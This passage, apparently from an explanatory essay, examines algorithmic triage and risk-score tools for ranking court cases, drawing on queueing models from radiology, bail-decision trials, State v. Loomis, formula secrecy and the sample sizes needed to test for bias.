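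The software saved diseased patients only a few minutes at 30 percent load, but about 36 minutes at 80 percent. (The paper's text gives the second figure as "about an hour," which can't be right because the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes in this model.) The benefit was smaller with two radiologists. It also disappeared as the threshold fell toward flagging every image, since images that all have priority are read in the order they arrive.

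Those savings are for patients with the one disease the software looks for. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several diseases and found that other urgent patients can wait longer. One scenario included patients with three dangerous brain conditions, listed here in a hypothetical order of urgency: a blocked artery, bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid) and bleeding beneath its outer covering (subdural). Software looked for the first and third conditions but not the second. Patients with the blockage or subdural bleeding saved time, while those with subarachnoid bleeding waited significantly longer than they would have without any software.

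So a more urgent group waited behind a less urgent one, which could happen even if the software made no mistakes about the diseases it was built to find. The same could happen in a court with a very accurate tool for detecting domestic violence, if families locked out of their homes are in the same queue and no tool detects their cases. Mastrianni and colleagues also found that some of the overlooked patients got earlier attention because the bleeding software flagged them by mistake.

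Both studies consist of calculations and simulations. Mastrianni and colleagues say that researchers have checked the single-disease model against real clinical data but have not yet checked the version with several diseases.

Ranking errors can be hard to detect from waiting times in a real queue. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) examined 413,893 emergency-department visits at a Boston hospital, comparing the time patients spent there by race, gender, age, language and insurance. It compared patients whom staff had placed at the same level of urgency, which avoids the misleading group averages in the court example. But if staff underrate one group's emergencies, those patients' long waits will look normal for their assigned level. A court that compared waits within priority tiers would miss the same kind of error.

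The choice of what to compare also affects how much data a court needs. In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated an emergency department with two patient groups and 12 possible rules for priority and fast-track treatment. They tested three limits on the gap between the groups, each using a different measure: the average wait, the 90th-percentile wait (which only a tenth of patients exceed), and the average of the longest tenth of waits. They set the limits so that all three led to the same best rule, with the same loss of overall performance.

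The three limits were not equally easy to verify. With 5,000 samples, each covering one simulated day, the researchers' method could reach an 85 percent chance of picking the right rule when the limit applied to average waits, but not when it applied to either measure of long waits. In a separate test with a few extremely long waits, checking the limit on the worst tenth of waits took more than three times as much data as checking the limit on averages. This is a problem for courts, because the people whose cases wait longest are the most likely to be harmed, and a court can't repeat the same period thousands of times to collect enough data.

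### Where courts differ from the model

The court example shows the direction and rough size of an effect, but it would be a poor forecast for a real court.

A few very long hearings can make the wait much longer, even if the average hearing length stays the same. If every hearing in the example took exactly one day, the first-come wait would be 4.5 days. If 95 percent took half a day and 5 percent took ten and a half days, the average length would still be one day, but the wait would be 26 days.

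Suppose one hearing in ten is adjourned without a result and the court has to repeat it in full. If the 90 percent load did not already include those repeats, the true load is 100 percent and the queue never stabilizes. Dijkstra's proof also requires that the order in which cases are heard does not affect how much work they need. In court it often does, since some disputes settle during a long wait and others become harder to prove.

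The conservation law assumes that the court never sits idle while a case is waiting. But when a trial collapses on the morning it was due to start, the courtroom may sit empty because the people in the next case had no notice. Courts also fix many dates weeks ahead, and in England's Crown Court a new urgent case does not automatically displace a trial that is already listed. A flagged case may have to wait for a gap, so the 1.1 days in the example is optimistic.

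If five judges shared one list at a 90 percent load and the model were otherwise identical, cases heard in order of arrival would wait only 1.5 days, because a single long hearing would no longer block all the others. Urgent cases would wait 0.5 days with a lawyer and 1.0 without, so the ratio between the groups would stay the same. Most courts fall between one shared list and five separate queues, because a family judge, for example, may not be able to take a fraud trial.

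The conservation law is less reliable with several judges. Dijkstra gives an example with two servers and three jobs, two of length 1 and one of length 2. Multiplying each job's wait by its length and adding the results gives 2 if both short jobs go first, but 1 if the long job starts at once. *Multi-Channel Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) notes that an earlier version of the law for several servers held only when both classes had the same distribution of service times.

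**Custody limits.** Many legal systems limit how long a defendant can be held in jail before trial. A jailed defendant's case becomes more urgent as that deadline approaches, whatever its initial score. If custody cases made up 30 percent of the docket in the example and always went first, the average wait for other flagged cases would double, from 1.1 to 2.2 days.

### Safeguards against indefinite delay

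If the court always hears flagged cases first, an unflagged case can wait a long time. In the example at a 90 percent load, about 8 percent of unflagged cases wait more than 30 days, compared with 4.5 percent of all cases in first-come order. Some of these delayed unflagged cases are urgent ones that the tool missed. About 4 percent of urgent cases without lawyers wait that long, compared with 1.6 percent of urgent cases with lawyers.

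#### Maximum waits

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how long any case may wait. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020) write in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* that health systems often set a target time and the share of patients who must be seen within it. Under fixed priorities, the top classes may meet their targets easily while lower ones miss theirs, as Boelema and Dams (2023) point out in *A Stochastic Fluid Model Approach to the Stationary Distribution*. A court could therefore move any case that reaches its limit to the front of the queue.

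By the conservation law, if the limit takes half a day off the average unflagged wait, it adds two days to the average flagged wait, raising it from 1.1 to 3.1 days. At this load, no rule for ordering cases can guarantee a 30-day maximum. Hearing cases in order of arrival keeps the longest wait as short as possible, and even then 4.5 percent of cases wait more than 30 days. A court that promises such a limit has to be able to add hearings.

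#### Priority that grows with waiting

A gentler method lets every case gain priority as it waits, with flagged cases gaining it faster. Suppose an unflagged case gains priority half as fast as a flagged one. It then goes ahead of any flagged case that has waited less than half as long. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, give formulas for the average waits, which produce these results at a 90 percent load:

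| Average wait in days | Flagged | Unflagged | Urgent, with a lawyer | Urgent, without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases always first | 1.1 | 11.0 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Unflagged gain priority a tenth as fast | 2.0 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Unflagged gain priority half as fast | 5.4 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| First come, first served | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Further down the table, the gap between the groups narrows, but urgent cases in both groups wait longer. The rule shortens the wait for urgent cases that the tool missed and lengthens it for those it found, and here it found more than it missed. A court that reported only the gap could present the third row as an improvement in fairness, although urgent cases without lawyers would wait 1.7 days longer. Routine cases benefit most. The rule may still be justified, because people with routine cases also have a claim to be heard eventually.

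Letting unflagged cases gain priority as they wait delays flagged cases much more as a court approaches its capacity. At a 99 percent load, flagged cases would wait 1.2 days if they always went first, but 55 days if unflagged cases gained priority half as fast as flagged ones. Oz and colleagues therefore recommend that health systems under severe pressure always treat the lowest-priority class last and let priority grow with waiting only among the other classes. They also show that switching to fixed priorities during a surge keeps the queues of high-priority patients short.

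The advice is harder to accept in a court whose backlog grows every year. Such a court has more work than it can finish, and under fixed priorities the whole excess falls on unflagged cases, whose waits grow without limit. That may be tolerable in a hospital facing a temporary surge, but in a court it could mean that some people never get a hearing because of a score.

Bilodeau and Stanford study a variant in which low-priority cases begin to gain priority only after a set delay. The delay keeps recent unflagged arrivals from overtaking flagged cases, and until it ends, an unflagged case waits as it would under fixed priorities. But for certain combinations of waiting targets, they found that having no delay was always better.

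#### Reserved slots

A court can also reserve some hearings for the cases that have waited longest. If it reserves every fifth hearing in the example, a flagged case that would have been next sometimes waits about a day longer, and the average wait for unflagged cases falls very little. The reservation matters more as more cases are flagged, because every fifth hearing would still go to an unflagged case even if flagged cases could fill the calendar.

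Reserving slots for urgent cases is riskier, because the slots may go unused. If the court loses 5 percent of its hearings this way, the average wait in the example rises from 9 days to 19. The court can avoid most of that loss by offering an unfilled slot to the next case that is ready, but only if the parties can come at short notice.

#### A second look at unflagged cases

None of these safeguards helps the court find the urgent cases that the tool missed. *Scheduling with Predictions* (Cho, Henderson and Shmoys, 2022) models a medical queue in which the radiologist learns a case's true urgency partway through reading it and can then put a routine case aside. This suggests that courts could have someone briefly check unflagged files before the hearing.

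Suppose staff telephone the people in unflagged cases and find half of the urgent cases the tool missed in each group. The average wait for urgent cases would fall from 3.1 to 2.2 days for people with a lawyer and from 6.0 to 3.7 days for people without one. Routine cases would wait slightly longer, and the calls would use staff time but no courtroom time.

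## How judges and court staff use scores

A second look at unflagged cases helps only if the people reviewing them can spot what the tool missed. Courts often assume they can. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as the score did not decide the sentence. The best evidence on how people use scores comes from bail decisions. Researchers have run trials in two states, and a change in a third state's law made it possible to measure the effect of scores there.

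### People compared with COMPAS

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people recruited online, with little or no criminal justice experience, predicted reoffending in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS. They also found that a simple model using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well.

In its reply, equivant suggested that the researchers had built and tested the two-input model on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. This objection is weak because a model with two inputs has little room to fit accidental patterns in thousands of records. The company also argued that crowds are known to predict well, so matching one confirmed that COMPAS worked. But this doesn't explain why COMPAS did no better than a model that used only two facts about each person.

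Lin and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment in 2020 and got nearly identical results under the original conditions, in which participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people were much less accurate than statistical models. The models were also more accurate when both had more information about each defendant. Judges have long files and rarely get prompt feedback, so the 2018 result is better evidence against COMPAS than for human prediction.

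Those experiments compared people with software, but in court the person deciding usually sees the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which people given an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for Black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

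### Kentucky's default

Kentucky's judges had access to risk scores in bail cases before June 2011, when a new law began recommending release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The law made no recommendation for high scores. Judges could depart from the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a set of slides about the reform.

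The law professor Megan Stevenson first studied the change in 2018 by following bail decisions over time. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared the change in decisions for low and moderate scores, which gained a recommendation, with the change for high scores, which did not. She also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, before and after the law, to account for differences at the cut-off that existed before the law.

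The recommendation increased release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This was a relative increase of about 50 percent, which implies that judges had previously chosen such release in only about 20 to 30 percent of these cases. The relative increase was also about 50 percent for defendants close to the cut-off, although another version of Albright's paper gives 30 to 40 percent.

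The law also required judges to consider scores they had previously been free to ignore, so some of the effect might come from judges paying attention to a score for the first time. Albright reports that the effect remained significant after conservative adjustments for other possible explanations.

Her own explanation is that following a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible, but a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with the legislature that wrote it. The recommendation can therefore change the decision even if it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

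#### Who benefited

Everyone with a given score received the same recommendation, but Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score. This was mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same low score, and each releases 25 percent without money bail. Judge West sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and Judge East sees 20 white and 80 Black. After a new recommendation, West releases 45 percent of each race and East releases 30 percent of each. Together they now release 42 percent of white defendants and 33 percent of Black defendants, a gap of 9 percentage points, even though each judge releases both races at the same rate.

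Stevenson had also found that differences between places could widen racial gaps. Rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained before the reform, according to Stevenson's figures as quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. The statewide rule therefore took effect in places that already had different detention habits, and those places responded to it differently.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

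The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions use at the first bail decision. It combines age with eight facts about criminal history to estimate whether a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. Local rules turn the scores into a release recommendation.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers provided the PSA in a randomly selected half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this the first randomized field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

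*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges made the first decision alone in an online system, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they looked up. In a random half of cases, they also saw the PSA.

The table compares the published figures. "Release" means release without cash bail, and the last two rows are shares of the cases with that recommendation.

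| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| PSA recommended release, but judge set cash bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| PSA did not recommend release, but judge ordered it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by only about 6 percentage points. When judges disagreed, those in Dane County were usually more lenient than the recommendation, while those in Utah were usually harsher. The scores use the same formula everywhere, so if judges were mainly correcting its mistakes, their overrides would probably be more similar. Different local rules for turning scores into recommendations may explain part of the contrast, and the rest probably reflects how judges in each place were already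 setting bail.

#### Effects on outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final Dane County results. The PSA changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, 45 percent were released without cash bail when the PSA was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

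New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and 27 percent without it. The researchers found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. First, the PSA did not distinguish well between higher- and lower-risk people in Dane County. Second, the type of bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrested people, so better decisions could not have improved outcomes much.

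#### Effects on accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because, once a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem because the cases with and without the PSA contain a similar mix of people. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate.

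The Dane County study found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when they had the PSA. It also estimated that always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions did, especially for nonwhite defendants, so the judges' discretion limited the harm from a weak tool. A large language model also did worse than the judges, though that result may not hold for newer models.

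Whether the PSA improved judges' decisions in Utah depends more on one's values. Judges who saw the PSA set cash bail less often, so their decisions look better if one considers unnecessary cash bail a serious harm. If one weighs the outcomes differently, judges may do better without the PSA, or the data may not show which is better.

### Whether overrides are right

An override shows that someone disagreed with a tool, but not who was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines this question using bail decisions in one US city. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

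The data begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. *Man and machine* notes that the study covers only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. It also reports that the weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The better judges may have been choosing more useful facts from the same files.

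This doesn't necessarily contradict the Dane County result, where following the tool would have made decisions worse, because the two courts had different tools and judges, and Dane County's tool predicted poorly. People can correct a weak score, but they can also override a good one and make a worse decision, so a court can't use either result to prove that its own staff will catch mistakes.

Public scrutiny doesn't reliably help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little. This fits Albright's idea that people follow recommendations partly to avoid blame.

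Some overrides in Utah may have had a basis. When judges without the PSA set cash bail against its recommendation, 14.0 percent of defendants had new criminal activity, compared with 9.8 percent when the judge and the PSA both favored release. Imai and colleagues warn against reading too much into these rates, because they don't show what would have happened under the other decision.

Judges sometimes override scores for reasons other than the risk of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that, in the Virginia research that found shorter sentences for young defendants, judges at first changed their sentences in response to a risk score and later relied on it less. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he is less to blame, in which case the decision should not be counted as a failed prediction.

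### From bail to case ranking

None of these studies took place in a listing office. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes deciding which cases to hear and when as part of judges' "invisible labor", which legal scholarship has largely overlooked. Any claim about how staff will treat a ranked list is therefore at least partly an inference from how scores are used in bail decisions.

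The evidence is strongest on defaults. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* distinguishes four arrangements: no algorithm, predictions only, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. A tool that lists cases in filing order with an urgency score beside each one offers only predictions. Sorting the same cases by score adds a recommendation about which to hear first. Kentucky's experience suggests that adding a recommendation can change decisions even when the scores stay the same.

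The size of the effect in a listing office is unknown. Kentucky's judges had to write a reason only when they departed from the default, so their behavior could reflect the effort of writing one as well as fear of blame. Changing a ranked list probably takes more effort. To move up the case in 60th place, a clerk has to open the file, recognize why it cannot wait and, because slots are limited, choose another case to delay. A judge setting bail can release one defendant without having to detain another.

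Staff with hundreds of files may check only the top of the list carefully and miss urgent cases near the bottom. This is plausible, but it is also an inference, because these trials did not compare busy and quiet offices.

In Utah, judges worked alone from paper files, much as a listing officer might, and no party argued before them. They still rejected the PSA's recommendation in more than half of cases. Seeing the PSA changed how often they agreed with the recommendation about as much as it did in Dane County, where the lawyers could see it too. This is some evidence that people don't necessarily defer to a score when no party argues.

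That comparison is weak because the two places differ in many other ways. Utah's judges were also making a legal decision about a particular person's arrest and bail, and a clerk may feel less free to reject a ranked list than a judge would to reject a score. In England's Crown Court, lawyers can tell the judge why a case belongs in a particular priority tier, so this concern applies mainly to later choices among cases in the same tier.

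If Albright's explanation also applies to listing, staff would have a reason to leave the software's ranking unchanged. A clerk who leaves a low-ranked case where it is can point to the software if something goes wrong, but one who moves it up has to justify why another case lost its date. This is a prediction that a court could test.

The lack of effect on outcomes in Dane County is less likely to carry over to software that ranks cases. Changing the type of bail seemed to affect few people's behavior, but moving a case forward or back necessarily changes how long someone waits.

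### What a useful review needs

#### Reasons that staff can check

The PSA report gives judges the scores, the value of each input, the past events behind those values and the recommendation. A case-ranking tool could also show the reasons for its rankings, for example that a case is near the top because a custody limit expires on March 14. Staff can check that date, but can do much less with only a score of 8 out of 10.

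The report should also list the information the tool lacked. A low score means something different when the form covered housing and the tenant had a secure home than when the form left housing out. But explanations may not improve decisions much. Judges in Dane County had the scores and the reasons for them, and their decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

Imai and colleagues point out another limitation of ordinary risk scores, which predict what will happen without an intervention but not whether the intervention would help. This distinction also matters for urgency. Suppose two tenants have lost their homes. One home is still empty, but the landlord has lawfully let the other to a new family. Both tenants have suffered serious harm, but an early hearing may help the first tenant more. The reasons staff receive need to include what a hearing this week could prevent or repair.

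#### A record of what staff changed

For each override, the court should record who moved the case, where it was in the list before and after, and why it was moved. The court should also record which cases someone reviewed but did not move. Otherwise, a low override rate could mean either that staff agreed with the list or that they never looked at it.

If staff must give a reason only when they change the software's ranking, accepting it is easier than changing it. A court could narrow that difference by offering a short menu of reasons for changes and asking staff to explain why they left the ranking unchanged in a small random sample of cases. The menu should include practical reasons, such as an interpreter's availability, so that nobody later mistakes a change made for such a reason for a judgment about urgency.

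#### Overrides by group

Correct overrides can still make a tool's effects less equal. The tool in the queue example finds a larger share of urgent cases from people with lawyers than from people without them. Suppose staff move up a missed case only when someone telephones about it, and lawyers telephone for 60 percent of their missed urgent cases while people without lawyers telephone for 20 percent of theirs.

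| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found by the tool | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| After staff respond to calls | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| If staff make the calls and find half of those missed | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

Every override in the second row corrected a mistake, but the gap grew. In the third row, staff searched for missed cases instead of waiting to hear about them, and the gap halved.

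A court should therefore compare how often staff move up cases with similar scores in each group, and have someone who does not know about the overrides judge a sample of the files. It should make these comparisons within each office and across all of them. Checking only within offices would miss the gap between Judge West's and Judge East's defendants, because each judge treated both races alike. The comparison may be unreliable if there are few overrides. If 12 of 20 overrides were right for one group and 9 of 20 for the other, chance could easily explain the difference.

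#### A trial of the list

A court can also withhold the ranked list at random to test whether it improves decisions. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that showing a score in one case does not affect the decision in another, and this cannot be true when cases compete for the same slots. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges and Dane County's data to examine how a trial's design can change its estimated effect.

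Randomizing by whole weeks or separate courtrooms would avoid much of the problem. In some weeks staff would see the ranked list, and in others they would see cases in order of arrival. The court could then compare how long urgent cases waited in each group, with urgency judged by someone who had not seen the scores.

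## Disclosure, outside testing and the law

A court can test its own list, but the people on it and outsiders usually can't. In July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica published its article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, which raised the question of how much these people are entitled to see.

### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other three charges into account. A COMPAS report attached to his file rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

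Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS had denied him due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways. The formula was a trade secret, so he could not check the accuracy of information used against him. The score described a group, so his sentence was not based on him as an individual. And the program took his sex into account.

Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. On secrecy, she noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could dispute any of them. Loomis and the judge had seen the same report, but in the precedent he relied on, a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defense never saw.

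This deals with wrong entries but not with a wrong formula. If COMPAS gives arrests too much weight, a correct count of 12 still produces a misleading score, and a defendant who sees only the count cannot show it. The same problem arose in the argument about sex, where Loomis said the program treated being male as a risk factor and the state said it only compared him with other men. Neither side could prove its account. The court did not decide which was right, but upheld the use of sex on the ground that it made the scores more accurate.

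The court let judges consider COMPAS but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
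- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

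The third warning doesn't tell a judge whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

*Loomis* would be a weak basis for demanding the formula that ranks a court's cases. The ruling starts from an established right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Bradley writes that due process requires less for routine correctional decisions than for sentencing. Setting a hearing date is arguably even less like sentencing. But the ruling's warning about local validation applies directly, because a tool built on one court's cases may rank another court's cases badly.

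### How secrecy misled the auditors

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that secrecy also misled ProPublica. The violent-scale formula in Northpointe's guide multiplies age by a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. The researchers plotted Broward County defendants' scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age. Those scores often belonged to people with no criminal history, for whom little except age should count. If the formula were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

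They lay on a curve, as did those for the general scale. The researchers estimated that the general raw score fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score came from a regression that used three broad age bands, which treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. According to the estimated age curve, the younger person's raw score would be 0.78 higher with everything else equal, about a sixth of the full range in Northpointe's composite norm group. If the Black defendants in a band were younger on average, part of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues found that after subtracting the age curve, adding race to their models barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly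 on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Their argument weakens the 45 percent figure but does not affect ProPublica's error rates, which come from comparing scores with later arrests and do not depend on any assumption about the formula. They also concede that only COMPAS's designers could verify the reconstruction.

Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied that the guide gave practitioners an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote this reply and object that readers will assume a printed equation is the actual one. The researchers had counted charges and found surprisingly little connection between the score and criminal history. Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests, and when the researchers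 switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship. Their wrong guess about the formula supports their case against secrecy.

Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using the tools has full access to the tools' variables, logic and scoring. That access did not help Loomis, and the state's lawyer could not explain the program to the justices. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let anyone read the formula but stop competitors from using it.

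#### Errors in one person's score

Secrecy also makes it hard to find a mistake in a single score. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had worked to keep a clean record, lost a parole bid partly because of a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how he had to collect other prisoners' reports and compare them with his own to work out how one answer might affect a score. Some men who had been violent in the previous two years had low scores, and on their forms the evaluator had answered "no" to a question about it.

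Rudin and colleagues found a Broward defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, whose violence score was 1, the lowest possible. They could not tell whether someone had mistyped his record, the program had miscalculated, or the formula really produced a 1. They suggest that if staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, almost every questionnaire with more than 100 items could contain several errors. This is slightly overstated, because with 137 items and independent errors, the average form would have 1.4 mistakes and a quarter would have none. The violence score uses at most 26 items, and at the same error rate those items would be free of mistakes on at least three-quarters of forms, which is a good reason to keep a tool short.

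Publishing a scoring formula lets a lawyer recalculate the score, but it doesn't prevent data entry errors. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple scoring system with a published formula, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release.

Disclosing how a case-ranking tool works lets lawyers tailor their filings to it, which is mostly not a problem with COMPAS. If lawyers learn that a frail witness adds three points, they will mention frail witnesses more often. Secrecy is a poor defense, because lawyers who appear in the same court every week will work out what succeeds, while people without lawyers will not. English judges already use published criteria. Asking for evidence of the facts that move a case up is a better protection.

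### What outsiders need

ProPublica could test COMPAS without seeing the formula because Florida's public records contained the scores, later arrests and each defendant's race. ProPublica then published its data and code, and later researchers used them to find its mistakes.

Outsiders may have more trouble getting a court's ranked lists than ProPublica had getting COMPAS scores, which came from a sheriff. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover courts, and many states have separate rules for court records. Agencies also often refuse to release information about software they bought from private companies, saying it is proprietary. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba considers public records law a neglected way to challenge such refusals. It is simplest for a court to deal with the problem before buying a tool, by making the right to test it and publish the results a condition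 of the contract.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, goes further in its *Requirement 8*. It wants the training data, algorithms and models of risk assessment tools open to researchers before and after deployment. That would be difficult for a tool trained on family cases, because the files name children and describe abuse. A court could publish the formula and error rates, and let approved researchers examine the files under supervision.

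#### Records to keep

None of this helps if the court has not kept the right records.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each score, with its date and the case's place on the list that day | Nobody can reconstruct which cases were competing for the same slots |
| The version of the tool, its settings and the facts it used | A test mixes results from different tools |
| Changes that staff made to the order | The tool gets blamed, or credited, for decisions by staff |
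| Filing, scheduled and actual hearing dates | Nobody can convert ranking errors into days of waiting |
| Urgency, as judged later by someone who has not seen the score | There is no outcome to test the score against |
| Group data for the people on each side | Nobody can compare groups |

The daily list is the easiest item to lose, because most case-management systems store only the current state of a case, so each day's ranking overwrites the last.

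#### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool misses 28 percent of urgent cases in one group and 48 percent in another, the same false negative rates as COMPAS had for Black and white defendants. A court can estimate how many urgent cases it needs from each group, n, with a standard formula:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates. With the constant 7.85, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap (its *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

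| False negative rates | Urgent cases needed in each group | All cases in each group, if 5% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 28% and 48% | about 90 | about 1,800 |
| 28% and 38% | about 340 | about 6,900 |
| 28% and 33% | about 1,300 | about 26,500 |

Most courts can't fill in the last row. Somebody would have to read the files to find out which cases were urgent, and 53,000 files at 10 minutes each would take one person about five years. Reading every flagged file and a random sample of the rest would be quicker, but urgent cases are rare among unflagged files. If one in 50 unflagged files is urgent, a sample of 500 will contain about 10, too few for a precise estimate.

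Small courts should be careful about announcing that they found no bias. With 100 urgent cases in each group, a test has only a 12 percent chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 28 and 33 percent. The court should publish the range of gaps its data cannot rule out. Courts could also pool their cases if they use the same version of the tool and still examine each court's results separately.

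#### Dockets that record no race

Many civil and family dockets don't record race, which prevents the comparison that ProPublica made. A tool can still treat groups differently, since addresses and the wording of documents can stand in for race.

The best source is usually the people themselves. A court can ask an optional question at filing and store the answers where neither the tool nor the listing staff can access them. Some people will decline, and those with the most reason to distrust the court may decline most often.

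Researchers can also estimate race from surnames and neighborhoods. If a fifth of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to how the tool treats people, actual false negative rates of 28 and 48 percent would appear as 32 and 44 percent. The test would then need about 250 urgent cases per group instead of 90. If the tool also performs worse in certain neighborhoods, the estimate could exaggerate the racial gap instead of shrinking it. These estimates are useful for a statistical check but not for labeling any one person.

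European Union law gives special protection to certain kinds of personal data, including race, so collecting data on race needs a specific justification. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 extended the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most courts can already compare people with and without lawyers, people who do and don't need an interpreter, or different courthouses.

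### Whether the EU AI Act covers case ranking

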